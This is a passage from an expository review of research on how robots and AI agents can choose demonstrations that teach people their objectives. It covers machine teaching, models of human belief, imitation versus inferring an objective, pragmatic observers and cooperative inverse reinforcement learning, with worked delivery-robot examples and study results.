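The same number can measure how difficult a test question is. A person with only a rough idea of the weights will probably predict the right route if many objectives would produce it, but needs to know the weights almost exactly if few would.

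### What 162 people learned

Lee and colleagues ran two studies with three small grid games: the delivery task, a game with two goals that had different rewards, and a game with a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each move. Plain shapes and colours stood in for mud and the other objects, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already thought about them. Participants knew which events affected the score but not by how much. After watching the demonstrations for a game, they drew what they thought was the best route on six new grids, two at each level of difficulty.

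The difficulty measure predicted people's performance well. Across both studies, people drew the best route on 89% of the easy tests, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. They were also less confident on harder tests.

In the first study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per game, with low, medium or maximum information. Those who saw the maximum-information demonstrations, chosen by SCOT, got 61% of the tests right, compared with 65% for medium information and 67% for low. Exact observers should have learned the most from the SCOT demonstrations. The differences are not significant, but 18 people per group may be too few to detect a moderate difference. People also tended to rate the demonstrations as less informative the more information they contained by the program's measure (p = 0.04).

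In the second study, 108 participants saw five demonstrations per game. Whether the demonstrations went from easy to hard or from hard to easy made almost no difference, and both groups got 89% of the easy tests and 69% of the medium ones right. A third group saw only highly informative examples and did about as well overall. It got 46% of the hard tests right, compared with 34% for the easy-to-hard group (p = 0.05), perhaps because those tests resembled the examples it had seen.

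Simple scenes that changed little from one to the next had a clearer benefit. On hard tests, people who saw them got 45% right, compared with 31% for people who saw cluttered scenes with large changes. The benefit did not appear on easy or medium tests. The comparison group's scenes were deliberately bad, so the difference shows how much poor design can lower scores and doesn't measure an improvement over ordinary scenes. Surprisingly, people rated the simpler scenes as more puzzling and more effortful, which the researchers attributed partly to vaguely worded questions.

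### What the person already expects

The order may have mattered so little partly because the program scored every example as if the observer had seen nothing before it. A repeated demonstration would have scored as high as it did the first time. Such scores can be misleading. Demonstration B rules out only 14 of the 180 degrees for a newcomer, but for someone who has seen A, it cuts the remaining 27 degrees to about 13, ruling out more than half of what they still considered possible.

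Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore scored each example by

gain = size of the region before the example / size of the region after it.

For a newcomer, A has a gain of 6.8 and B has a gain of 1.1. Once the newcomer has seen A, B's gain rises to 2.1, and showing A again has a gain of 1, which means it adds nothing.

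The researchers also changed which alternatives the program compares with the robot's route. Standard IRL changes one action and assumes that the robot acts optimally afterwards. This can produce alternatives that no person would think of, such as a route that avoids mud at first and drives through it later. Someone who has just seen the robot avoid mud is more likely to expect a complete detour. They call the route a person expects a counterfactual.

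Their program samples sets of weights that the person might currently believe in, and works out the route that each would predict in every available situation. Each prediction that differs from the robot's real route gives a constraint:

w·(μ(real route) − μ(expected route)) ≥ 0,

where μ again counts the features along a route. The program shows the example with the highest gain, updates its estimate of what the person believes, and repeats until no example would add anything.

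The researchers also made the measure of test difficulty depend on the person's beliefs. A test is now easy if most of the objectives the person still considers possible imply the right answer. Suppose the person must predict whether the robot will drive through a patch of mud or take a four-action detour around it. Most objectives on the half-circle imply the right answer, that it will drive through, so the old measure rates the test as easy. But for someone who has seen only A, just 47% of the remaining range implies this.

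### Gains on hard tests, losses on easy ones

The 2022 study recruited 216 people and kept 212. One group saw examples chosen in light of what the person likely expected, and the other saw examples chosen by the 2021 method. Half of each group also learned one trade-off at a time. In the delivery task, for instance, they first learned how mud compares with extra actions, then how recharging the battery does, and finally how all three combine.

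The new difficulty measure also predicted performance, with 86%, 71% and 40% of answers correct on easy, medium and hard tests. This doesn't show that it is better than the old measure, because the researchers didn't compare the two directly and chose the tests by assuming that everyone had the same beliefs.

Choosing examples that contradict the program's estimate of what people believe had no significant effect on scores overall (p = 0.49). It raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% and lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83%. The easy tests relied mostly on what the early demonstrations taught and the hard tests on what followed, so Lee and colleagues later suggested that the lesson had moved on too quickly. People also found these lessons more effortful, which is understandable when the examples are chosen to contradict their beliefs.

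The averages for the four groups give a more precise picture:

| How the program chose examples | One trade-off at a time | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| 2021 method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Against expectations | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Against expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The whole loss on easy tests came from the group in the third row. People who also learned one trade-off at a time did as well on easy tests as anyone, and had the highest average on hard ones. Teaching one trade-off at a time had no significant effect across the whole study, but it may have helped people with a lesson that was otherwise too surprising. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to use slightly less informative examples in two of the games to make the third group's lesson as long as the others.

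Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, reanalysed the results by game and found that the trade-off between easy and hard tests was significant only in the skateboard game. There, choosing examples against expectations raised scores on hard tests from 27% to 49% and lowered them on easy tests from 77% to 59%. This game is difficult because the value of fetching the skateboard depends on how far away it is and how far the robot has to go afterwards.

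### Keeping track of one person's beliefs

A program that chooses its lesson in advance can't slow down for someone who has fallen behind. In a 2024 study, Lee and colleagues had their program test people during the lesson and revise its estimate of what each person believed.

Exact inference can't cope with wrong answers. Suppose a person has seen A, so the program assumes they know that mud costs at least two actions. In a test, they drive through mud to save two actions, which implies that they think it costs at most two. An exact model is left with a single value, exactly 2, and another mistake could leave it with none. The researchers replaced it with a particle filter, a method that represents uncertain beliefs by a large number of guesses. It works as follows:

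1. Start with many candidate beliefs, called particles. Each is a complete set of weights that the person might have in mind, with a probability attached.
2. Turn each new piece of evidence into half-space constraints. A demonstration gives constraints that favour the robot's route over the routes the person might have expected. A wrong answer gives a constraint that favours the person's own route over the correct one.
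3. Leave the probability of every particle on the consistent side of the constraint alone. Multiply the probability of each particle on the other side by exp(−κd), where d is its distance from the boundary, and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Check whether a few particles now hold most of the probability. The usual measure is 1/Σp², which equals the number of particles when all are equally likely and 1 when a single particle has all the probability. If it falls too low, draw a new set of particles, mostly near the likely ones, with a little random variation.
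5. If an answer contradicts nearly everything the filter believed, reset it by adding new particles throughout the region that fits the answer.

The reset comes from robot navigation, where a program that tracks a robot's position has to start searching again if someone carries the robot somewhere else.

The number κ sets how sharply the filter penalises inconsistent beliefs. Lee used κ = 2, which seemed to give a good balance between signal and noise. Since d can't exceed 1, even the most inconsistent belief keeps exp(−2), or about 14%, of its relative probability after one constraint. For the delivery robot, with only the mud and action weights, step 3 gives these results:

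| | c = 1 | c = 3 (true) | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for A, a two-action detour | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplier for B, crossing to save four actions | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Probability after A | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Probability after A and B | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The filter never rules out the true value, but it gains very little information from B. Penalties of 4 and 5 are less than three degrees apart on the circle, so the filter treats c = 5 as almost consistent with the crossing. A person who thinks in numbers of actions might see a bigger difference. The filter also scores c = 3 and c = 5 equally on the detour, so it can't predict the overshoot that a Boltzmann observer would show.

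### Demonstrate, test, correct

The program divides the objective into small facts, such as "mud costs at least two actions" and "mud costs less than four". Each lesson covers a few related facts, with one demonstration for each where possible. The program then tests the person on a grid that looks different from the demonstrations and contains distractions.

If the person draws the wrong route, the program shows it beside the correct one. It uses the mistake to work out which fact the person has missed, demonstrates that fact in a simple scene, and tests the person on it again. To choose the new demonstration, it takes 25 well-spread beliefs from the particle filter and considers what the person would expect under each. If the person fails again, the program gives only tests and corrections until they get one right, then moves on to the next lesson.

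This design draws on two ideas from education research. The first, the zone of proximal development, is that people learn best from material slightly beyond what they can already do. The second, the testing effect, is that people learn more when they spend some of their study time answering questions.

The researchers compared three versions of the program:

| Version | What the person received | Average regret |
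|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.42 |
| Partial loop | Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full loop | The same, with remedial demonstrations and further tests | 0.24 |

The researchers recruited 206 people and analysed data from 68 in each group. Everyone learned a delivery game and a skateboard game, then drew routes on six new grids for each game. The researchers measured the regret of each route.

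The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with the open loop (p = 0.027). The open loop was a strong baseline because it used the 2022 method, which chooses examples based on a typical person's expectations. The researchers also matched the three versions for length, with a median of 11 demonstrations and tests in the delivery game and 22 in the skateboard game, so longer lessons don't explain the full loop's advantage.

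The improvement again came mainly from the skateboard game, where average regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The overall averages imply a smaller fall in the delivery game, from about 0.22 to 0.15. Lee also reports no significant effect on a simple count of right and wrong answers. So the full loop made people's mistakes less serious, but there is no clear evidence that people made fewer of them.

It is also unclear which part of the loop helped. The partial loop's regret did not differ significantly from either of the others', but its average was much closer to the full loop's. Tests and corrections alone might therefore account for most of the improvement, and the remedial lessons, which depend on the particle filter, might add little. Both groups that took tests also practised the exact skill that the final assessment measured. To find out whether modelling each person's beliefs is worthwhile,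 researchers would have to compare the full loop with one that gives the same number of remedial examples but doesn't use the filter to choose them.

The researchers ran the full-loop group first because they needed its median lesson length to design the other two, so they can't have assigned people at random between the full loop and the other versions. They also removed two people from this group and none from the others. One had made no mistakes on the diagnostic tests, and the other had needed an unusually long lesson.

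People didn't notice the benefit, and rated their understanding of the robot similarly in all three groups. In the skateboard game, they found the partial loop harder to use than the open loop, and several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Showing people their mistakes without further teaching may frustrate them even if it helps them learn.

### Later methods

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* used the same filter to plan a fixed lesson. It asked some of its 39 participants to correct a robot's mistakes, but found that this had no significant effect on their test scores.

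Other researchers have kept the idea of choosing examples against a person's current beliefs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses this kind of teaching as policy summary, which conveys an agent's behaviour through selected sequences or critical states. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe a Bayesian version in a workshop volume, *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Their program gives each action a score:

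score = P(a | s, true objective) / average of P(a | s, R) over the objectives R that the person may believe in.

An action scores highly if the agent is likely to take it but the person doesn't expect it. By Bayes' theorem, a Boltzmann observer who sees the action would multiply the probability it gives the true objective by this score. After demonstration A, the delivery robot's observer gives the true penalty a probability of 0.37. A second two-action detour scores 0.94, so it would lower that probability slightly, while the crossing in B scores 1.36 and would raise it to 0.51.

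The program plans a whole sequence of actions to maximize this score. In a simulated grid with three goals, its actions conveyed the rewards more accurately than ordinary expert behaviour did. The observers were programs that followed the assumed learning rule, so the result doesn't show whether people would learn the same way.

In related work with the roles reversed, a person teaches a machine but may misjudge what it has learned so far. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) studies an agent that learns a rule from a person, looks for signs that the person has misjudged its progress, and adapts its feedback. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) applies machine teaching to this feedback. A robot learning a person's preferences picks the statement that would best correct the person's picture of what it currently believes. In an earlier study with people,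 statements chosen to allow for the teacher's likely biases led to more informative teaching.

People also need to understand how a machine has changed after they teach it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each round, the program switched the agent to whichever of several trained policies best matched the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They already knew how many points each event was worth, so they had to judge the agent's competence but not infer the right objective.

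The researchers analysed data from 280 people in four groups. One group saw both policies on the grid where they had given corrections, another on a random grid, and a third on the grid where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and had to accept every update. The most important difference was in how often people rejected updates that made the agent worse on average across 18 grids. People who saw the grid with the largest score difference rejected 72.7% of these updates, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the grid where they had given corrections.

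The familiar grid was better for judging whether an update had helped on that grid, and people who saw it felt they understood the effect of their corrections better. That feeling could be misleading, because an agent can improve on the one grid a person is watching and get worse elsewhere. The p-values are probably too low, since the tests treated each person's repeated choices as if they came from different people, but the 31-point gap on harmful updates is still large. However, the grid with the biggest difference isn't always representative, and a policy that fails badly there could still be the better one overall.

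## Whether people infer an objective or copy behaviour

Most of the lessons described so far are for an observer who infers the agent's objective and then works out how the agent would pursue it. A person might use a simpler method, imitation, which here means predicting what an agent will do from what it did in similar situations, without inferring any objective. A passenger who has seen a car brake behind three lorries can predict that it will brake behind a fourth without knowing how it weighs safety against speed. Imitation may also partly explain why Huang and colleagues' participants predicted badly when they had seen only the opposite strategy.

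### Two patches of mud

Suppose two people have watched the delivery robot take the two-action detour around the mud in demonstration A and cross the mud to save four actions in demonstration B. They now have to predict whether it will cross two patches in a row or take four extra actions to avoid them.

An exact observer has learned from A and B that crossing one patch is as bad for the robot as taking between two and four actions. Crossing two patches is therefore as bad as taking between four and eight actions, so the observer predicts a detour. The prediction is correct because the true penalty for two patches is 6.

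An imitator looks for the most similar scene. If they compare scenes by the number of patches and the length of the detour, the closest is B, which differs from the new scene by only one patch. The robot crossed the mud in B, so the imitator wrongly predicts that it will cross again.

Watching the robot go around the two patches would correct the imitator, but the exact observer would learn nothing from it, because they already know from A that a patch is at least as bad as two actions. An exact observer needs examples that determine the trade-offs, which they can then apply to scenes that look quite different, whereas an imitator needs an example close to each kind of scene they will have to predict. But an imitator doesn't have to plan or know what the actions do, and can predict a robot whose behaviour isn't optimal for any objective.

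### A lesson for each kind of observer

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built lessons for observers who infer an objective and for observers who copy behaviour. A program taught these lessons first to other programs and then to people. Each lesson showed a fixed number of states and the action the agent took in each.

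The researchers used maximum-entropy IRL to model observers who infer an objective, and SCOT to choose the demonstrations for them. If SCOT covered every constraint before the lesson was full, they filled the remaining places with random demonstrations.

The model of an imitator links every state to every other, with stronger links between more similar states. The actions in the lesson spread along these links, so the model predicts that the agent will act in an unfamiliar state much as it did in similar ones. To build a lesson, the teaching program tests each possible example by adding it and updating the model, then keeps the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

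The researchers tried both lessons on a grid of coloured tiles, a small version of the video game Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment. In the simulator, the agent reads six measurements of a patient's condition and decides whether to give each of two drugs. The lessons they later used with people gave these results for simulated observers:

| Lesson built for | Simulated observer | HIV, all unseen states | HIV, test questions | Grid, all unseen states | Grid, test questions |
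|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitates | 89% | 67% | 63% | 78% |
| Imitation | Infers an objective | 44% | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Inferring an objective | Imitates | 76% | 33% | 24% | 11% |
| Inferring an objective | Infers an objective | 91% | 78% | 91% | 100% |

An observer could learn almost nothing from a lesson designed for the other kind of observer. On the grid, the observer that infers an objective predicted 91% of actions correctly after the lesson designed for it, but only 20% after the lesson designed for the imitator, no better than random guessing. In Pac-Man, however, it did about as well with either lesson.

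The test questions exaggerate one of these losses. Lage and colleagues deliberately chose lessons and questions on which matched observers did well and mismatched ones did badly. In the HIV simulator, the wrong lesson lowered the imitator's score by 13 percentage points across all unseen states but by 34 points on the nine test questions.

### How people used the lessons

The researchers then recruited 147 people online. Each saw one lesson for either the HIV simulator or the grid, predicted the agent's action in nine new states, and described how they had decided. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements so that participants couldn't rely on medical knowledge.

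| | HIV | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| People who described imitation | 78% | 15% |
| People who described inferring an objective | 1 person | 27% |
| Correct predictions after the imitation lesson | 45% | 38% |
| Correct predictions after the objective lesson | 33% | 37% |
| Correct predictions by random guessing | 25% | 20% |

In the HIV task, most people matched the new patient's measurements to those in the examples, and they did significantly better with the lesson built for imitation (p < 0.001). To infer an objective, they would have had to work out how each drug changes six unfamiliar measurements, which is harder than seeing where a move leads on the grid. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may imitate more in unfamiliar settings.

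The 12-point gain in the HIV task was measured on test questions that the researchers selected to separate the two lessons, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary cases. The lessons also differed in layout. The imitation lesson showed 12 separate states, while the other showed four sequences of three, and the states within a sequence were probably more alike.

On the grid, the choice of lesson made no significant difference, even among people who described inferring an objective. Those people still got 66% of predictions right, compared with 27% for the imitators. However, the two groups had only 20 and 11 people, and those who inferred an objective may simply have been more careful. Most of the other descriptions were too vague to classify.

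People also used features that the models did not. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to tile colour. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) reports a similar mistake among people watching an agent learn a task. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", but its reward had nothing to do with safety. People who make this mistake are inferring an objective, but the teacher's set of candidate objectives may not include it.

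### Mixing the two

Psychologists have studied the same question with simpler tasks, in which copying an agent and inferring its goal lead to opposite choices. People in these tasks usually watch the agent and then choose for themselves, so the results are less direct evidence of how people predict an agent's behaviour.

*No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2025) uses a fishing game in which only one kind of fish is worth points, and only a computer-controlled mentor knows which. Boat X catches that fish 20% of the time, boat Y 80% of the time, and boat Z never. Participants know what each boat tends to catch. They watch the mentor choose X over Z, then Y over Z, then X over Z again, and must then choose between X and Y themselves. Someone who copies the mentor's most frequent or most recent choice takes X, while someone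 who has worked out which fish is valuable takes Y.

A mixture of inferring the goal and copying the mentor's last choice best fitted the choices of 226 people. The researchers expected people to rely more on inference when more money was at stake, but multiplying the rewards by ten had no detectable effect.

Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, had used a similar task with slot machines in two studies of 30 people each. They also found a mixture of copying behaviour and inferring an objective, and the best model gave more weight to whichever strategy was more reliable at the time. This would explain why people imitated in the HIV task, where inferring an objective was harder.

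People also differ from one another. *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025) describes a study in which researchers sorted over 1,000 people into imitators, people who inferred the goal, people who did both, and people who seemed not to learn.

People seem to infer rather than copy when copying would clearly fail. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, had 43 people watch two agents choose among slot machines that dispensed food. One agent shared the participant's tastes and the other had different ones. A model of inference fitted almost every participant's choices better than a model of imitation did, even when the imitation model could reverse the choices of the agent with different tastes. But participants had learned the agents' tastes beforehand and had to infer which foods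 the machines dispensed. They therefore used a known objective to infer a fact about the world, which is the reverse of what a robot's passenger has to do.

### Asking people to explain a robot

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis that Rithika Narayan finished in May 2025, looked at how people explain a robot's behaviour while they are learning its objective. As in Lee and colleagues' work, a program taught the 39 participants the delivery and skateboard games through demonstrations, tests and corrections, with plain shapes in place of mud and other objects. Everyone saw the same demonstrations, but the tests during the lesson took three forms:

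| Group | What each test asked for | People at first | People who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Draw the robot's route | 14 | 12 |
| Self-explanation | Draw the route and explain it | 13 | 8 |
| Erroneous examples | Explain why a given route is wrong, then draw and explain the right one | 12 | 10 |

The wrong routes were common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' earlier study. School pupils who correct mistakes of this kind often remember the material better, though the benefit may appear only later. Narayan therefore tested participants straight after the lesson and again 24 to 36 hours later.

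Narayan predicted that, compared with the other groups, people who corrected erroneous examples would draw more optimal routes, have lower regret, improve more on both measures between the two tests, rate the tests as more helpful, and find the lesson more taxing. The results supported none of these six predictions. The p-values for the effect of test format ranged from 0.23 to 0.93.

In the thesis, Narayan nevertheless suggests that people may remember the robot's behaviour better if they explain their reasoning and correct mistakes, but calls the evidence a trend, not conclusive. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations drew more optimal routes on the second test than on the first, while the control group drew fewer. These differences were not significant, and five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group never took the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would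 need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

The 363 written explanations provide more useful evidence. Two coders classified them, and Narayan then grouped the 25 people who had written them by their most common type:

| Most common type of explanation | People |
|---|---|
| Features, costs and trade-offs, as in IRL | 15 |
| The task or its instructions | 4 |
| How confident or confused they felt | 3 |
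| Copying earlier demonstrations | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

One participant reported "testing my theory of green's value", while an imitator wrote that they had simply followed an earlier demonstration. The 15 people who mostly cited features and trade-offs tended to do better on both tests than every other group except the "other" category, which contained one person. The thesis had only two imitators, too few to show much about how well imitation works.

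Some of the classifications are also uncertain. The coders agreed on 78% of the explanations that they both read. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The reported kappa was 0.63, which Narayan calls moderate agreement. This value implies that the coders would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance. A few different coding decisions could move a person to another group, which matters because some groups contain only two or three people.

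Asking for explanations may also have encouraged the reasoning that Narayan wanted to measure. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which thinking aloud didn't change people's performance, but having to explain their thinking improved it. A person who had copied a route might also mention costs when asked to justify it, especially if asked why another route was wrong. The control group wrote no explanations, so nobody knows how its members reasoned. The lesson was designed to teach trade-offs, so it could also have encouraged all three groups to reason in the way Narayan wanted to measure.

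The categories also leave out a third way of predicting the robot. Someone who writes that it avoids yellow squares has mentioned a feature, but may have learned a fixed rule instead of a penalty that a long enough detour would outweigh. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, used such rules to predict people, with a machine as the observer. Their method uses a language model to write short programs that could explain a person's moves on a grid, then uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the programs that fit those moves. It predicted people's next moves better than the imitation and goal-inference methods it was compared with, and about as well as human observers. However, the researchers had asked the people on the grid to act out set routines such as patrolling, which suited a method that looks for routines. Human observers were better at predicting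 some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

### When the teacher doesn't know its observer

A teacher that can ask questions should include some that imitators and people who infer the objective would answer differently, such as the one about two patches of mud. Suppose the teacher starts by considering the two kinds of observer equally likely, and assumes that each gives its typical answer 80% of the time. If the person predicts that the robot will cross, as an imitator typically would, the probability that they are an imitator rises to 0.80. If they also give the imitator's answer about a different scene, it rises to 0.94.

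These questions have to use unfamiliar scenes. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, Herzog and Goldwater (2025) review experiments in which people who learned a rule and people who memorised examples did equally well on familiar items and differed only on new ones. Their own study found that people's preference for one strategy was fairly consistent across tasks and unrelated to working memory. But they note that prompting people to compare examples can help them find the rule, so a teacher may be able to change how someone learns as well as adapt to it.

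*Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) gives a procedure for a teacher that doesn't know how a machine learner updates. The teacher chooses a question, estimates the learner's current policy from its answers, and selects a demonstration. The procedure assumes that the learner infers an objective, so a teacher of people would also need to consider that they might imitate the demonstrations.

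If the teacher can't ask questions, it should combine the two kinds of lesson. The delivery robot would show A, B and the detour around two patches. The third demonstration corrects the imitator without making an exact observer's inference worse. It also raises the probability that the Boltzmann observer from earlier gives the true penalty from 0.51 to 0.62. In a larger task, the teacher could first show the demonstrations that identify the objective, then use the remaining demonstrations for varied situations that the observer is likely to meet. Lage and colleagues tested the two lessons on people only separately. The closest test of a combined lesson is Huang and colleagues' lesson with coverage, which had only a borderline advantage over ordinary driving.

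The right balance between demonstrating trade-offs and showing typical cases depends on whether the observer can work out what the agent's actions do. A person watching a robot cross a grid usually can, so most of the lesson should demonstrate the robot's trade-offs. But someone watching an unfamiliar medical treatment probably can't, and would learn more from seeing a wide range of typical patients treated.

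## When the observer knows it is being taught

The observers so far have mostly ignored how demonstrations were chosen. An exact observer who sees the delivery robot's demonstrations A and B draws the same conclusions whether the robot picked those patches of mud to teach or came across them on its rounds. A person who knows the robot picked them can also ask why it didn't pick something else.

A pragmatic observer assumes that the teacher chose its behaviour in order to teach, whereas a literal observer assumes that the teacher is simply doing the task. The term "pragmatic" comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) discusses an experiment in which someone looks at three apples and says that some of them are red. That is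 literally true if all three are red, but listeners tend to conclude that not all of them are, because a helpful speaker would have said "all" if they were.

### Learning from what the teacher left out

Suppose the delivery robot can give only one demonstration, to an observer who considers mud penalties of 1, 3 and 5 equally likely. The robot picks a patch of mud that it could avoid with either two or four extra actions, then takes its best route. An exact, literal observer would hold these beliefs afterwards:

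| Demonstration | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses mud to save two actions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A: takes a two-action detour | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: crosses mud to save four actions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Takes a four-action detour | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Demonstration A leaves the literal observer undecided between 3 and 5. A pragmatic observer treats the robot's choice of A as evidence that the penalty is 3, because if it were 5, the robot could have shown the four-action detour to rule out 3. If the robot always picks the best demonstration available, the pragmatic observer can learn from A alone what previously took both A and B. If the robot only favours better demonstrations, choosing each in proportion to the belief it would produce in the true penalty, the pragmatic observer gives c = 3 a probability of 0.60 after A.

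The reduction can be much larger. The robot that might avoid one of 20 floor materials had to cross all 20 to teach a literal observer that it avoids none. A pragmatic observer needs to see it cross only one, because a robot that avoided some material would have demonstrated avoiding it instead.

Brown and Niekum built this reasoning into a Bayesian IRL program that looks for objectives under which the demonstrations are both optimal and informative. It scores a candidate objective R by

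P(D | R) ∝ exp(−σ × gap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R),

where D is the set of demonstrations and the product is the usual softmax probability of the actions in it. To find the gap, the program runs SCOT, the greedy teaching method, to work out which lesson a good teacher would have given for R. It then compares how closely that lesson and the real one, cut to the same length, pin down the set of objectives that share R's optimal behaviour. The number σ sets how confident the observer is that the teacher chose informative examples, and at σ = 0 the program is an ordinary literal observer.

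In one small example, an agent moves along a row of white, orange and black squares. A single demonstration fits several policies, and the literal program rates them all equally. The pragmatic program favours the policy that values orange and black equally and prefers both to white. A teacher that always preferred black could have shown that preference more clearly by starting at the far left and walking all the way to the right.

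Brown and Niekum also tested the program on a simulated task of placing a ball in one of four bins, using 50 random objectives. The program learned from fewer demonstrations than the literal program did. But SCOT generated the demonstrations, so the program's assumption about its teacher was exactly right.

*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) describes a more cautious learner program that looks for evidence of teaching before drawing pragmatic conclusions. The tutor, also a program, draws coloured balls, most of which are purple. If the tutor's choices look improbably selective five times in a row, the learner concludes that purple balls don't matter for the goal.

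### Each side reasoning about the other

A teacher who knows that the observer is pragmatic can choose demonstrations differently, and the observer can take that into account in turn. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, define cooperative inference by the pair of equations that Shafto and colleagues tested on people, with the exponent α set to 1 and one addition to the teacher's equation:

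P_teacher(d | R) ∝ P_observer(R | d) P(d).

The new term, P(d), is the teacher's prior over demonstrations, which can make awkward or costly ones less likely.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A robot watches a person walk to a destination and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is off-limits, the person always takes the pavement. If the grass is fine, a person who is just walking takes either route with equal probability. With equal priors throughout, one round of reasoning goes like this:

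| Step | Route | Grass off-limits | Grass fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal teacher: probability of the route | Pavement | 1 | 1/2 |
| | Grass | 0 | 1/2 |
| Literal observer: belief after the route | Pavement | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| | Grass | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher planning for a literal observer: probability of the route | Pavement | 1 | 1/4 |
| | Grass | 0 | 3/4 |
| Pragmatic observer: belief after the route | Pavement | 4/5 | 1/5 |
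| | Grass | 0 | 1 |

Each row for an observer adds up to 1, and so does each column for a teacher. The teacher in the third step rescales the literal observer's beliefs in the "grass fine" column from 1/3 and 1 to 1/4 and 3/4. The pragmatic observer then applies Bayes' theorem to this teacher's probabilities. Seeing the person on the pavement is now stronger evidence that the grass is not fine to walk on, because someone who wanted to show that it was fine would probably have walked on it.

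With further rounds of the recursion, the observer's belief that the grass is fine, after seeing a walk on the pavement, falls from 1/5 to 1/7, 1/9 and so on towards zero. In the limit, each route identifies one objective with certainty. Yang and colleagues proved that, for tables with equal numbers of demonstrations and objectives and equal priors, the recursion converges if every objective can be matched with its own fitting demonstration. It reaches perfect communication exactly when there is only one such matching. Here the only matching pairs "off-limits" with the pavement and "fine" with the grass.

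A little noise breaks this condition. Suppose people walk on off-limits grass one time in ten. Every route is then possible under both objectives. After seeing someone take the pavement, the literal observer gives "grass fine" a probability of 0.36. The pragmatic observer gives it 0.27 after one round, and further rounds never bring it below 0.25. The Boltzmann observers in earlier sections never rule anything out, so this kind of recursion can't make them certain either.

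A teacher who strongly prefers the best demonstration can convey more, but Wang and colleagues showed that this makes the exchange more fragile. A strong preference magnifies even slight disagreements about which demonstration best fits which objective, and the two sides can end up with completely mismatched codes. With a moderate preference, small differences in their assumptions change the result only slightly. In simulations, pairs that ran the full recursion also coped better with such differences than pairs that stopped after one step, but people probably don't reason through many rounds. These results also cover only small differences, so they may not hold when the observer assumes it is being taught and the demonstrator isn't teaching at all.

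### A game with one informed player

Cooperative inference treats successful communication as the aim, but the teacher usually wants the observer to understand the objective so that the observer can put it to use. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human teacher and a robot observer.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a robot act together, but only the human knows the objective. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action, and receive the same reward, which the human's objective determines. Both get more reward if the robot understands the objective, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to.

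CIRL was proposed because ordinary IRL assumes that people pursue their objective as efficiently as they can. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A person might teach the robot better by pointing out where the spare coffee is and explaining what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

In the main example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, which lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

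Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that assumes it is watching such an expert would infer only that θ is below one half. Its average estimate would be about one quarter, so it would make 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two items are equally valuable and makes 50 of each:

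| The human makes | Value | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

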